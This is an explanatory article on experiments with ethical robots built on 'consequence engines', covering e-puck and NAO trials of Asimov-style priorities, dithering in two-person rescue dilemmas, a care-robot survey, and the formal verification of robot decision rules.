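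The 2016 preprint combines the human's score, *q(h)*, and the robot's, *q(r)*, into a total for each option:

- IF the human has given no order and *q(h)* is above 0.75, the total is *q(h)* + *q(r)*.
- ELSE the total is *q(h)* alone.

The program then subtracts the lowest total from the highest. If the difference is more than 0.2, the ethical layer imposes the option with the highest total. Otherwise the robot continues toward its current goal.

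Simply adding the two scores could lead a robot to protect itself and let the person come to harm, as in the collision example. The 0.75 threshold prevents this. When there is no order, an option that leaves the human in danger gets at most 0.75, while one that leaves the human safe gets more than 0.75 even before the program adds the robot's score, so every safe option for the human ranks above every unsafe one.

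The program gives the human's safety strict priority only when the human is within 36 centimetres of the danger. Beyond that distance, it trades one agent's safety against the other's. For example, it would rank an outcome with the human 0.4 metres from the danger and the robot 1 metre away (0.82 + 1.00 = 1.82) above one with the human 1 metre away and the robot 0.3 metres away (1.00 + 0.62 = 1.62).

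### Four experiments on the order of priority

Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to test whether the robot prioritized the three laws correctly. They ran five trials of each with the same code, changing only the robots' goals, the command given and which table was dangerous.

| Experiment | What the proxy does | Robot's initial goal | Dangerous table | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
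| Self-preservation | Stands still | B | B | Goes to A |
| Obedience | Stands still and orders the robot to B | B | B | Goes to B |
| Human safety | Walks toward A | B | A | Blocks the proxy, then goes to B |
| Safety against an order | Orders the robot to B and walks toward A | B | A | Blocks the proxy, then goes to B |

The scores explain each result. The calculations below assume that the tables are at least a metre apart and that a proxy standing still is at least a metre from the danger, so distant positions score about 1.00.

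**Self-preservation.** The proxy scores 1.00 whichever table the robot goes to. The robot scores 0.08 if it goes to B, for a total of 1.08, and 1.00 if it goes to A, for a total of 2.00. The difference of 0.92 is above 0.2, so the ethical layer sends the robot to A.

**Obedience.** The proxy said "Go to location B" aloud, and the ethical robot's speech recognition set B as its goal. Because the robot had been given an order, only the proxy's score counted. That score was 1.00 for both tables. With no difference between them, the ethical layer did not intervene, and the robot walked to the dangerous table.

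The preprint's formula does not reward the robot for obeying. An order removes the robot's own safety from the total, and the ordinary controller continues to the place the human named. If the controller had headed for the wrong table by mistake, the ethical layer would not have corrected it. The journal version uses a different formula, with a separate score for obedience: 1 for following an order, −1 for disregarding it, and 0 if there is no order.

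**Human safety.** Suppose the proxy is 2 metres from table A and walking toward it. The next table shows the preprint's totals for four targets, assuming that the robot arrives first and the proxy stops 0.5 metres short of it. (The distances are illustrative. The point on the path closest to the proxy is missing because the robot might not reach it in time. The journal version dropped such points from the list.)

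| Robot's target | Robot's score | Proxy's score | Total without an order | Total with an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Table A | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Path, 0.5 m from A | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Path, 1 m from A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Continuing to B scores 0.08 because the proxy would reach the danger. The best target scores 2.00, so the ethical layer sends the robot there. In the real trials, the robot ended up closer to the danger than the proxy did because it had to get in front of the proxy. Vanderelst and Winfield described this as some harm to the robot, but it could be very small on their scale, where a robot half a metre from the danger still scores 0.92.

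Once the proxy had stopped, the program listed only the two tables as targets, and the robot went on to B.

**Safety against an order.** In the last column, the gap between the best and worst options is still 0.92, so the robot leaves its route to B and blocks the proxy. Afterwards both tables give the proxy the same score, so the ethical layer stops intervening and the robot carries out the order. In an extra version where A was safe and B was dangerous, the robot went directly to B as ordered, so it did not treat every walking proxy as someone to rescue.

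The last two experiments look the same to an observer, because in both the robot blocks the proxy and then goes to B. Its "disobedience" is a delay in carrying out the order. An order such as "stay where you are" or "let me pass" would have been a harder test, because the robot could not have saved the proxy first and obeyed afterwards.

The last column also shows a weakness in the preprint's rule. An order to go to B removes the robot's safety from every comparison, including those unrelated to the order. The two points on the path then score almost the same, even if one is more dangerous for the robot. Standing on the danger itself scores only 0.08 less. Winfield's IF-ELSE rule had a similar fault.

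The journal version also changed the 0.2 test. It says the ethical layer imposes the best option only if it beats the *next best* by at least 0.2, so that small errors in the scores don't make the robot switch between targets. As written, this rule would prevent some rescues. If the two best points on the path were about equally good, neither would beat the other by 0.2, and the robot would carry on to B while the proxy walked into danger. The robot did make its rescues, so the program may have worked differently from the description.

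### What the robot's speed hides

The ethical robot's top speed was about 0.08 metres per second and the proxy's was about 0.03. Vanderelst and Winfield slowed the proxy to give the ethical robot more room to intercept it.

The ethical robot was much faster than the proxy. A proxy 1.5 metres from the danger needed 50 seconds to reach it, and in that time the ethical robot could walk 4 metres, slightly more than the diagonal of the arena. It could therefore have started in any corner and still arrived first. The e-puck's advantage had been much smaller.

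The proxy also advanced only 3 centimetres between rounds of scoring, so the robot had dozens of chances to correct a bad guess. An adult walking at a normal pace covers 1.5 metres in little more than a second, which would leave time for one round. The experiments therefore tested whether the robot chose the right action when it had plenty of time, and provide little evidence about whether it could act quickly enough to help a person.

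Another difficulty is that the obstacle avoidance stopped each robot 0.5 metres from its goal, as well as 0.5 metres from the other robot. An unblocked proxy would therefore have stopped 0.5 metres from the dangerous table, where it scores 0.924 and the program counts it as safe. The simulator, however, placed an unblocked proxy at the table itself, where it scores 0.076. The robot responded correctly to the prediction, but under the program's definition of harm, the predicted harm could not have happened in the arena. Bremner and colleagues avoided this problem in their version by counting any robot within 1 metre of the dangerous table as in danger.

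There were also few trials. A robot that succeeded only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. Every trial used the same layout, as in the e-puck experiments.

In their version, Bremner and colleagues ran the robots even more slowly, at about 0.04 and 0.02 metres per second, and set the danger thresholds at 1.5 metres to leave a margin for error. The simulator still misjudged how long the movements would take, and the robot reached the proxy from the side instead of waiting for it on the path. The robot succeeded anyway because it updated its plan about once a second.

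The researchers then added a rule for when the human is still far from danger. Other things being equal, the robot should choose the point where it will wait longest for the human to arrive. For this test they also reduced the danger thresholds to 1 metre, so that the rule could take effect in a small arena. The robot now chose a point closer to the danger and met the proxy directly on its path. The sigmoid could not have produced this choice, because it depends on where the robots end up and not on how much time there is to spare, whereas a human rescuer would probably consider both.

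Bremner and colleagues also objected to combining everything into one number, even though the group included Winfield. A single score is quick to compute and easy to tune, but people can't easily see from it why one option beat another. Their program first compared the options on the human's safety. If the options were about equal, it compared how well they followed the order, and if they were still about equal, it compared them on the robot's safety.

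### Calling out "danger!"

In the four experiments, the robot treated anyone heading for the danger as unaware of it, as the e-puck had. It could not check this, so it would have blocked an electrician on the way to repair a faulty machine.

Winfield described a later extension in which the ethical robot calls out "danger!" to the proxy. If the proxy replies "ok, understood", the robot changes its model of the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it continue toward the danger zone. Winfield gave no results for these trials, so it is hard to say how reliably the exchange worked.

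Warning a person interferes with them less than blocking their path does, and it may be enough. It also gives the robot a simple way to revise what it assumes another agent knows.

The extension departs from Asimov's First Law, which makes no exception for people who knowingly walk into danger. After hearing "ok, understood", the robot does not intervene and lets the proxy come to harm. Many people would consider that an improvement, since adults are usually entitled to take risks, but it makes the robot's decision to intervene depend on two or three words. A child might repeat the phrase without understanding it, and a distracted adult might say it automatically.

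The Andersons' medicine robot handled refusals more cautiously, accepting a patient's decision to skip a dose only if the expected harm and the lost benefit were both below set limits. Vanderelst and Winfield had cited this robot's work as a real job their ethical layer could do, because the rule depends on predicted outcomes, though it would need little simulation. The "danger!" exchange, as Winfield described it, had no such limits, so the robot would stand aside for anyone who gave the right answer, whether the danger was a wet floor or a deep hole.

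## Two people in danger at once, 2014–2019

After the perfect score in trial 2, the Bristol group gave the e-puck a harder task. The ethical robot had the same starting point and destination as before, but two proxy humans, H and H2, now headed for the virtual hole from equal distances. Winfield believed that this trial and a later version with NAOs were the first experimental tests of a robot facing an ethical dilemma.

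The group ran the trial 33 times. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the counts:

| Proxies saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The robot therefore saved at least one proxy in about 58% of runs, and 22 of the 66 proxies overall. If it had ignored H2 and done as well with H as it did in trial 2, it would have saved 33. Detecting the second proxy apparently led it to save fewer.

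### How the robot lost both

There was usually enough time to save one of them. In his 2025 talk, Winfield described a run in which the robot could easily have reached H2, but both proxies fell into the hole. The videos showed the robot starting toward one proxy, turning toward the other and running out of time. This repeated switching between two rescues is called *dithering*, and it came about roughly as follows:

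1. The consequence engine predicts that both proxies will fall. Some of the 30 spots on the floor would let the robot save H and others would let it save H2, and the best spots for each have almost equal scores.
2. A small difference, such as a slight swerve by H, puts a spot near H on top. The robot drives that way for half a second and covers at most 5 centimetres.
3. The engine starts again from the latest positions, with no memory of the last choice. Saving H is worth no more than before, even though the robot has already made some progress toward H.
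4. Another small difference puts a spot near H2 on top, and the robot turns around.
5. Eventually no spot would save either proxy. The robot can no longer affect what happens to them, so it resumes its own journey.

Winfield and colleagues published snapshots of one such failure. At 5.7 seconds the robot had detected danger to both proxies, and at 7.6 seconds it still hadn't settled on one. By 10.5 seconds it was too late to help either. The engine had made nine or ten new decisions in the 4.8 seconds between detection and failure. The robot then turned back toward its destination and arrived at 21.2 seconds. In the typical run of trial 2, it had needed only 1.6 seconds to get from its turning point to the proxy's path.

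Winfield told Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, that the group took a while to find the cause. The robot recalculated everything from scratch every half second, so it could change its decision just as often. This had caused no problem with one proxy, because the robot had no one else to rescue.

### Why noise helped

Winfield and colleagues were surprised that the robot ever saved a proxy, since they had set up the dilemma to be evenly balanced. They attributed its successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy before the other, which gave the robot a head start on that rescue. Once that proxy had swerved away, the situation was much like trial 2, and the robot could try to save the other if there was time. In the three runs where it saved both, it reached the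 first very quickly and had just enough time left for the second.

A head start toward one proxy did not always lead to a rescue, because in some runs the robot detected the other almost immediately and turned away from the first.

Noise could therefore help or hurt. A difference in starting time lasted for the whole run and could give one rescue a real lead, but when the two rescues were ranked closely, a brief wobble in a proxy's path could reverse their order and make the robot turn back.

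### The humanoid that saved the slower person

Vanderelst and Winfield repeated the dilemma with NAO robots. The code was the same as in their experiments on Asimov's laws and could already handle more than one human. One proxy walked toward table A and the other toward table B, both of which were dangerous. The program added the two proxies' safety scores to get a single score for human safety.

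In some trials, the researchers made one proxy as fast as the ethical robot and left the other slower. The robot saved the slower proxy each time, whichever table that proxy was walking toward. The researchers also ran ten trials with both proxies set to the same speed. Their speeds still varied slightly at random, and the robot tried to save whichever proxy was slower.

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot gave priority to the person farthest from danger, which they had not foreseen. They thought a reasonable rescuer would first stop the person closest to danger and then try to stop the other.

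The cause was the sigmoid score, which rises with a person's predicted final distance from the danger. By the time the robot gets into position, the slower person has covered less ground and so stops farther away. Suppose the robot could stop the slower person 1 metre from danger or the faster one 0.5 metres from danger, and would lose the other person in each case:

| Outcome | Score of person stopped | Score of person lost | Sum |
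|---|---|---|---|
| Slower person stopped at 1 m | 0.999 | 0.076 | 1.075 |
| Faster person stopped at 0.5 m | 0.924 | 0.076 | 1.000 |
| Nobody stopped | – | 0.076 each | 0.152 |

Either rescue saves one person and loses the other. Rescuing the slower person scores 0.075 better only because the program rates being a metre from danger as slightly better than being half a metre away. A human rescuer would probably consider a person safe at either distance and pay more attention to how soon each person would reach the danger, which the score does not include.

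The preprint's formula may have strengthened this preference in a way that Vanderelst and Winfield did not discuss. The formula also counted the robot's own safety above a threshold of 0.75, which made sense for one person. With two people, saving one and losing the other gives a sum of at least 1.000 in the example. If the program applied the same threshold to that sum, it would have treated the loss of one person as no danger.

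The robot's own safety would then have affected whom it saved. To stop someone, it has to stand about half a metre closer to the danger than they do. It would be half a metre from the danger if it saved the slower person, for a safety score of 0.92, and right at the danger if it saved the faster one, for a score of 0.08. The total scores would be about 2.00 and 1.08, so most of the difference would come from the robot's own safety.

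Winfield's 2018 paper also plots five NAO trials in which the robot started at equal distances from the two proxies. In three, it first headed for the proxy approaching table B, then switched to the other. Winfield called the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributed the switching partly to its engine, which made a new choice about once a second. In a footnote, he described the robot's preference for slower proxies as a side-effect of how it selected actions.

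The two problems are probably connected. When the proxies move at nearly the same speed, small errors can change which rescue looks better. For example, moving a predicted stopping point from 0.50 to 0.55 metres from the danger raises its score from 0.924 to 0.953, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

In the NAO version, the robot could sometimes dither and still save both proxies because the NAOs walked so slowly. A video caption in *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) describes the robot as indecisive but able to save both.

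### Possible remedies

The published two-person trials did not test a fix for dithering, but their scores are enough to work out what some obvious fixes would do.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) left the two-person trials out of the journal version of the NAO paper. In that version, the best action must beat the next best by 0.2 before the robot switches to it. The two rescues in the table above differ by only 0.075, so this margin would block both.

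A margin works better if the program compares each new option with the rescue already under way. Suppose the robot is heading for the faster person, a rescue that scores 1.000. Another option would need at least 1.200 to replace it, but no rescue of a single person can score more than 1.076, so the robot would keep going. If the simulator later predicted that this rescue would fail, its score would drop to 0.152 and the robot could switch to the other person.

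The program could also choose one person and stick with that choice until the person is safe or out of reach. It should keep recalculating the route, because the robot still needs to correct its predictions every half second. Sticking with one person would probably have prevented most of the e-puck's 14 double failures. The robot could still have tried to save both by going to the second proxy after the first rescue.

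Commitment is a disadvantage when the first choice is a bad one. A robot that happened to start with the slower person would continue even if there was time to save both by starting with the faster one.

The NAO's program scored one action at a time, so it could not compare rescue sequences such as "stop B, then A" and "stop A, then B". Whether one person or both survive can depend on the order.

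Suppose both people are 1.6 metres from their dangers. The faster one walks at 0.08 metres per second and arrives in 20 seconds, while the slower one walks at 0.03 and arrives in about 53. The robot needs 12 seconds to reach either person's path and another 20 to cross to the other. (The speeds are those of the ethical robot and the proxy in the one-person trials, but the distances are illustrative.)

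| Order of rescue | Score after first rescue only | Final result | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower person first | 1.076 | Faster person reaches danger at 20 s | 1.076 |
| Faster person first | 1.056 | Both stopped, the second at 32 s | 1.960 |

A program that evaluates only the first rescue chooses the slower person and fails to save the faster one. If it evaluated the whole sequence, it would start with the faster person and save both. Vanderelst and Winfield considered this order reasonable, and the program would find it without a special rule about urgency.

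The plan depends on the first person staying out of danger after the robot leaves. An e-puck that has swerved away will probably stay safe, but someone who has only stopped to let the robot pass may start walking again. Planning also requires more computing, since each added step multiplies the number of futures to simulate.

**Urgency weighting.** Giving more weight to the person with less time left would take less computation than simulating a second rescue. If the program divided each person's score by the number of seconds before they reached danger, the robot in the example would go to the faster person first, which would correct the NAO's preference.

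Weighting by urgency can send the robot to the wrong person when the more urgent rescue is unlikely to work. Suppose one person is two seconds from a hole and the robot has a one in ten chance of reaching them, while it would almost certainly reach the other. The simulator predicts a single outcome for each action and gives no probabilities, so a slightly optimistic prediction could send the robot after the first person, and both people could die. Urgency weighting also doesn't prevent dithering if the two people have about the same time left.

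If the two rescues are equally good, the robot could choose between them at random. Each person would then have the same chance of being chosen, and nobody would have to decide which facts about them should count.

However, a lottery helps only if the program draws once and commits to the result. If it drew again at every decision, the chance of getting the same person ten times in a row would be 1 in 512, and the robot would dither more than before. The program should also check first whether the robot can save both people, because a lottery might pick the wrong order in the example above.

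A sensible strategy would be to look for a sequence of actions that saves both people, choose at random if only one can be saved and their chances are equal, and then stick with that choice unless the prediction changes substantially. The e-puck might not have been able to run enough simulations to search for such a sequence, but sticking with a choice would have added very little computation.

### Whom to save, and whether to save anyone

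Winfield explained on Robohub that the group had thought hard about adding a rule for choosing between the proxies. They left it out partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule, and partly because they wanted to test the robot with a balanced dilemma.

The second reason is a good one for an experiment, because a rule that always favoured H would have hidden the dithering, and the group might never have learned how the program behaved when its options were nearly equal.

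The first reason applies only to the question of whom to save. People may disagree about who should come first if one person is a child and the other an adult, or if one knowingly took a risk, so it makes sense for engineers to be reluctant to settle this in code. But almost any moral view would count losing both people, when there was time to save one, as worse than saving either of them. Engineers can therefore fix that failure without deciding whose life has priority.

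Robots with no rule for choosing whom to save could still favour one person. Small differences in timing helped decide which e-puck proxy survived, and the shape of a curve decided it in the NAO experiments. Dennis and colleagues found another accidental preference when they rebuilt the e-puck scenario as a small grid simulation. Their robot's first move always took it to the same corner, which could leave the hole between it and the second human, so the first human never fell in but the second sometimes did. They noted that choosing at random among equally good positions would have changed the outcome.

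The NAO's preference for the slower person is harder to classify. If the robot can save only one person, choosing the slower one is not obviously wrong and may be the safer choice, because there is more time to correct mistakes. The preference is clearly a fault when the robot could have saved both by going to the faster person first. Nobody had decided that slower people should have priority. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledged that the behaviour could be regarded as unethical, and argued that engineers should systematically check such programs for unwanted behaviour.

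### Asking people what a robot may do

If engineers shouldn't choose the rules alone, they need to find out which rules people would accept. In 2019, Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems of the Vienna University of Economics and Business surveyed people about a care robot with a single patient, but not about choosing between two people in danger.

Respondents read about Annie, who refuses to take her prescribed medicine. Vanderelst and Willems listed 12 things a robot might do. Six affected her privacy, such as telling her doctor, and six affected her autonomy, ranging from repeating the request to physically restraining her. Respondents first ranked each set of six by how seriously the actions violated her privacy or autonomy. They then marked which of the 12 they considered permissible in eight versions of the story. In each version, going without the medicine would lead to a different non-fatal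 condition. The researchers chose conditions ranging widely in severity, from 0.003 to 0.778 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death.

They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept 223 of the 304 who finished, excluding people who failed a control question or whose IP address was duplicated or appeared to be outside the United States.

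Agreement on the rankings was mediocre. On a scale called Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, it was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems also called the agreement about what the robot was allowed to do mediocre, although more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer for about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition. They derived five rules from the results:

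- The robot should always repeat its request that the patient take the medicine.
- It should never physically restrain a patient.
- It should always do something if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
- For the most severe conditions, it should record the refusal and inform a doctor, a trusted person or both.
- It should never limit a patient's autonomy over a less severe condition.

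These rules are specific enough to program, which is an advantage over general principles such as "respect autonomy". But the researchers were looking for rules that nearly everyone accepted, and a 75% majority can leave almost a quarter of people opposed.

The respondents also disagreed on some of the hardest cases, such as how far a robot may limit the freedom of someone who faces severe depression or severe Parkinson's disease without treatment. Their differing views on how invasive each action was did not explain this, since agreement was no higher when the researchers used each respondent's own ranking of the actions.

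Vanderelst and Willems suspected that people had filled in missing details about the robot and the situation in different ways. They expected more agreement about a real robot in a specific setting, but did not test this. Their method called for the views of patients, families and health workers, but half the sample was 34 or younger and only a few worked in health care.

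## Checking the robot's decisions by proof, 2015–2019

The Bristol group discovered the dithering and the preference for slower people by running trials with robots, but trials reveal only the faults that happen to occur in them. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher specialised in *formal verification*, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a program meets a written requirement. They worked with Winfield, and later also with Paul Bremner, to apply it to the ethical layer.

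### Trying every case

They used *model checking*, which Bremner and colleagues describe as a kind of exhaustive testing. A program called a model checker explores every state another program can reach and tests whether a given property always holds. A *state* is everything the program being checked has stored at one moment.

Suppose a robot has only two actions, A and B, and its simulator labels each one "safe" or "falls" for the woman near the hole. The property to check is that the robot never picks an action that lets her fall when the other would keep her safe. There are four cases:

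| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Robot picks | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Either | Yes |
| Safe | Falls | A | Yes |
| Falls | Safe | B | Yes |
| Falls | Falls | Either | Yes |

Since there are no other cases, this is a proof. If a programmer had reversed the comparison, the robot would pick B in the second row, and the checker would report that row as a *counterexample*. Engineers often learn more from a counterexample than from a successful proof, because it shows how the program fails.

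The checker runs the program on one set of inputs until the program finishes or reaches a state the checker has already examined, then goes back and tries different inputs. Because it follows the program from state to state, it can check properties that include words such as "always" and "eventually".

The drawback is that the number of cases multiplies. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

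### Why the layer is easier to check than the robot

A real robot and the people around it can be in infinitely many positions, so a checker cannot try them all. But the ethical layer makes its decisions using only a few facts from the simulator, such as "under action A, the human falls". A checker can try every combination of those facts without modelling floors, motors or legs. If engineers later change how the robot walks, they do not have to repeat the proof about its rules.

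This also narrows what they can prove. Bremner and colleagues accepted that nobody can guarantee that a robot will behave well in an unpredictable world, but they thought a proof could establish that it acts "for the right reasons".

### The consequence engine on a grid

The e-puck's program was in Python, and its ethical reasoning was mixed in with the rest of the control code. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the consequence engine for Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for *rational agents*, which are programs that make decisions from explicit beliefs and goals. A "belief" here is a stored statement, such as "human 1 is in danger", and doesn't imply a mental life.

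The new engine works in three steps:

1. It simulates each available action and attaches a list of outcomes to it, such as "human, collision" or "robot, hole".
2. It adds up the severity of the outcomes for humans and keeps the actions with the lowest total.
3. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot.

The ordinary controller then chooses whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its destination.

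Adding up the outcomes for all humans is meant to minimise the number of people harmed, but the result depends on the ratings. Winfield rated a bump 4 and a fall 10, so bumping into three people would total 12. With these ratings, the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. Dennis and colleagues did not discuss this consequence.

They first checked the engine together with a small simulated world, a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

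The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human who was about to fall. Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property for both humans: if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in.

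That result is surprising, since a robot with two people in danger should sometimes have to abandon one. It held because the robot had an accidental habit of moving to the same corner first. Whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked the way to the second person, so there was no safe path and the property did not require the robot to do anything.

Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell in, while the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875, or 23/32. The figure is exact for the grid, but it is a poor guide to the real robots:

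| | Grid model | E-puck trials |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 100% | 58% |
| Both humans saved | 28% | 9% |

Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could cross the whole arena in one step. The grid's humans also moved at random, whereas the e-puck robots standing in for humans drove steadily toward the hole.

### The engine without a world

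Dennis and colleagues removed the modelled world so that the result would not depend on the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions, *a1* to *a4*, and had the checker generate the predictions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a collision for the human and a collision for the robot. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes per action, and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions.

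They proved that if the engine selects *a1* and predicts that the human will fall into the hole under *a1*, it predicts the same for the other three actions, *a2*, *a3* and *a4*. They also proved that if the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, each alternative either does the same or involves a fall or a collision for the human.

A check like this can catch a badly chosen rating. If a programmer rated a fall and a bump both at 4, an action that let the woman fall would tie with one that bumped into her, and the engine could select the first. The checker would report this as a counterexample. But it would not have found the problem with three bumps, because each abstract action could include only one collision for a human.

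### A robot designed for checking

The 2015 proof was about a Java rewrite, and the engine that controlled the e-pucks was a different program. Bremner and colleagues wanted a closer connection between the proof and a working robot, so they designed their NAO's ethical layer with checking in mind. They had three requirements for it:

- **Proactive.** The layer can start an action of its own when doing nothing might violate an ethical principle.
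- **Transparent.** People can inspect the reasoning behind a decision.
- **Verifiable.** Engineers can prove that the reasoning respects the values it is supposed to respect.

The earlier NAO program had combined everything into one desirability score. Besides being hard for people to interpret, such scores are hard to check, because they can take endlessly many values. Bremner and colleagues separated the calculations from the decision instead:

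1. The ordinary controller suggests tasks, such as walking to table A or table B.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each task and measures it in five ways: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, its distance from its objective, how far it would walk, and how long it would wait for the human at the meeting point.
3. If every suggested task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the human's path, and the simulator tests those too.
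4. A decision module compares the tasks in pairs, using explicit rules, and picks the one that beats all the others.
5. A recorder, which they call an *ethical black box* after the flight recorders in aircraft, stores the measurements, the beliefs and the rule that led to the choice.

The decision module uses thresholds, so it ignores differences between outcomes that are all good enough. With a danger threshold of 1.5 metres, it rates leaving the human 2 metres or 3 metres from danger as equally safe, but rates 1.2 metres as safer than 1 metre. Setting these thresholds is also an ethical choice. Bremner and colleagues pointed out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make the robot more likely to protect itself.

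The researchers reported five tests and described one representative trial of each. Four were based on the earlier NAO experiments, and the robot again followed the laws in the right order. The researchers changed the test that combined a rescue with an order so that the proxy walked toward the dangerous table and had also sent the robot there. The robot blocked the proxy first, then continued to the table. The fifth test added the rule about waiting time.

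The recorder made it possible to reconstruct the robot's choices. In one rescue, the proxy would have been left too close to danger if the robot had chosen either table or the blocking point nearest the danger. The robot picked one of the other two blocking points because it would be farther from danger there.

### What they proved about the NAO

The property for Asimov's First Law is that the robot never picks a task when the simulator predicts that another task would be safer for the human. For two tasks, *t1* and *t2*, it looks like this:

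*always* ( chosen(*t1*) → *not* safer(*t2*, *t1*) )

The arrow means "if … then". "Chosen(*t1*)" means that the decision module has made *t1* the current task. "Safer(*t2*, *t1*)" means that, according to the simulator's measurements, *t2* would leave the human better off than *t1* by enough to count under the thresholds.

If *t1* is safer for the human, the module picks *t1*, and the property holds because *t2* is not safer. If *t2* is safer, the module picks *t2*, so the property holds because "chosen(*t1*)" is false. If the two are equally safe, the module compares them on other grounds, and either choice satisfies the property.

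Similar properties covered the other two laws. The robot may pick a task that follows an order less well only if the task is safer for the human. It may pick a task that is more dangerous for itself only if the task is better for the human or follows the order better.

The checker tried every combination of comparison results. Comparing two tasks on the three laws gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results, and comparing them on walking distance and waiting time adds more. The whole model had 1,192 states, and each of the three proofs took less than a minute on a desktop computer.

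With three tasks there are three pairs to compare, so the 27 combinations become 27³ = 19,683. Bremner and colleagues stopped this check after a week. They also tried to prove that the module always ends up choosing some task, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. In it, *t1* was better than *t2*, *t2* better than *t3*, and *t3* better than *t1*, or a similar cycle, so no task beat all the others and the module picked none.

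Real distances cannot go round in a circle like this. If *t1* leaves a person farther from a hole than *t2*, and *t2* farther than *t3*, then *t1* also leaves her farther away than *t3*. Bremner and colleagues added this assumption, and the three-task check became manageable:

| Property | Time with two tasks | Time with three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Obedience | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
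| Robot safety | 52 seconds | 76 hours |

The three-task model had 1,708,076 states. The proof that the robot always picks something took about three days.

In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues gave informal proofs that the assumption fits distances and times in the real world. The proofs also assumed that no two tasks ever have exactly the same measurement. If tasks tied exactly on every comparison, the module could not choose between them. Such ties must be rare with measured positions, but the researchers left removing this second assumption to future work.

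The check also covered fewer tasks than the robot compared in the rescues. Bremner and colleagues considered three enough because the planner adds three, but the robot compared those three points with the two tables, five tasks in all. These form ten pairs, which gives 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, combinations, though the assumption about distances would rule out many of them. The First Law property almost certainly still holds for five tasks, because the module picks a task only if it beats every other one, but the checker did not establish this.

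A final limitation was that the checker examined an automatic translation of the decision module into Java, while the robot ran the Python original. Bremner and colleagues recommended building a checker that works directly on Python. Agents written in a language called Gwendolen avoid the problem because AJPF checks the same code the agent will run, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes.

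Bremner and colleagues believed that theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot, though they had verified only the part that chooses between tasks.

### How a proved robot can still fail

**The prediction may be wrong.** If the simulator predicts that the woman will turn away before she reaches the hole, every task appears equally safe for her, and the robot continues to its destination. If she then walks straight ahead and falls in, the robot has still obeyed the First Law property, because that property compares predicted harms. The proofs therefore provide no evidence that a ballistic model predicts real people's movements well enough.

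**The robot may act too late.** AJPF can check that something eventually happens but not how soon. This limitation also affects newer work. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a verified safety agent on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The agent stops the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, without predicting consequences. The robot was required to stop immediately, but they proved only that an agent that believes it is too close eventually believes it has stopped. They relied on physical tests for the rest, and the robot stopped every time.

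**The robot may not consider the best action.** The First Law property compares only the tasks that the robot considers. If neither the controller nor the planner produces a task that would save someone, the module can pick the least harmful of several bad tasks and still satisfy the property. Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that their planner was unlikely to find the best solutions even in their simple arena, and suggested using machine learning to search for better ones.

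**A series of correct choices may end badly.** Dennis and colleagues noted that their engine looked only one action ahead, so it could move the robot into a position where every later action was bad, as it did when it sent the robot to the corner of the grid. The dithering e-puck is a similar case, since each turn toward the other proxy could have been the best choice at that moment. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes the same criticism of consequence engines and proposes keeping a running total of how far a robot's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable.

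Planning several steps ahead would address part of this. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, including Dennis, developed a planner that does so. Unlike the Bristol simulators, it also attaches probabilities to outcomes. They tested it in software on a dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla.

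In Kolker and colleagues' introductory version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of two hours if he waits, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Stealing the insulin endangers Carla as well. The planner looks for the course of action least likely to lead to justified regret, meaning that another course would have been better and this was foreseeable. The method can apply several moral theories at once, such as one that counts deaths and one that forbids theft. It would suit a rescue robot that cannot be sure whether someone will stop. Kolker and colleagues evaluated it with a case study rather than a proof.

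The rule a robot follows may itself be bad. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) described a simulated smart home that they had programmed with the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The home would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night.

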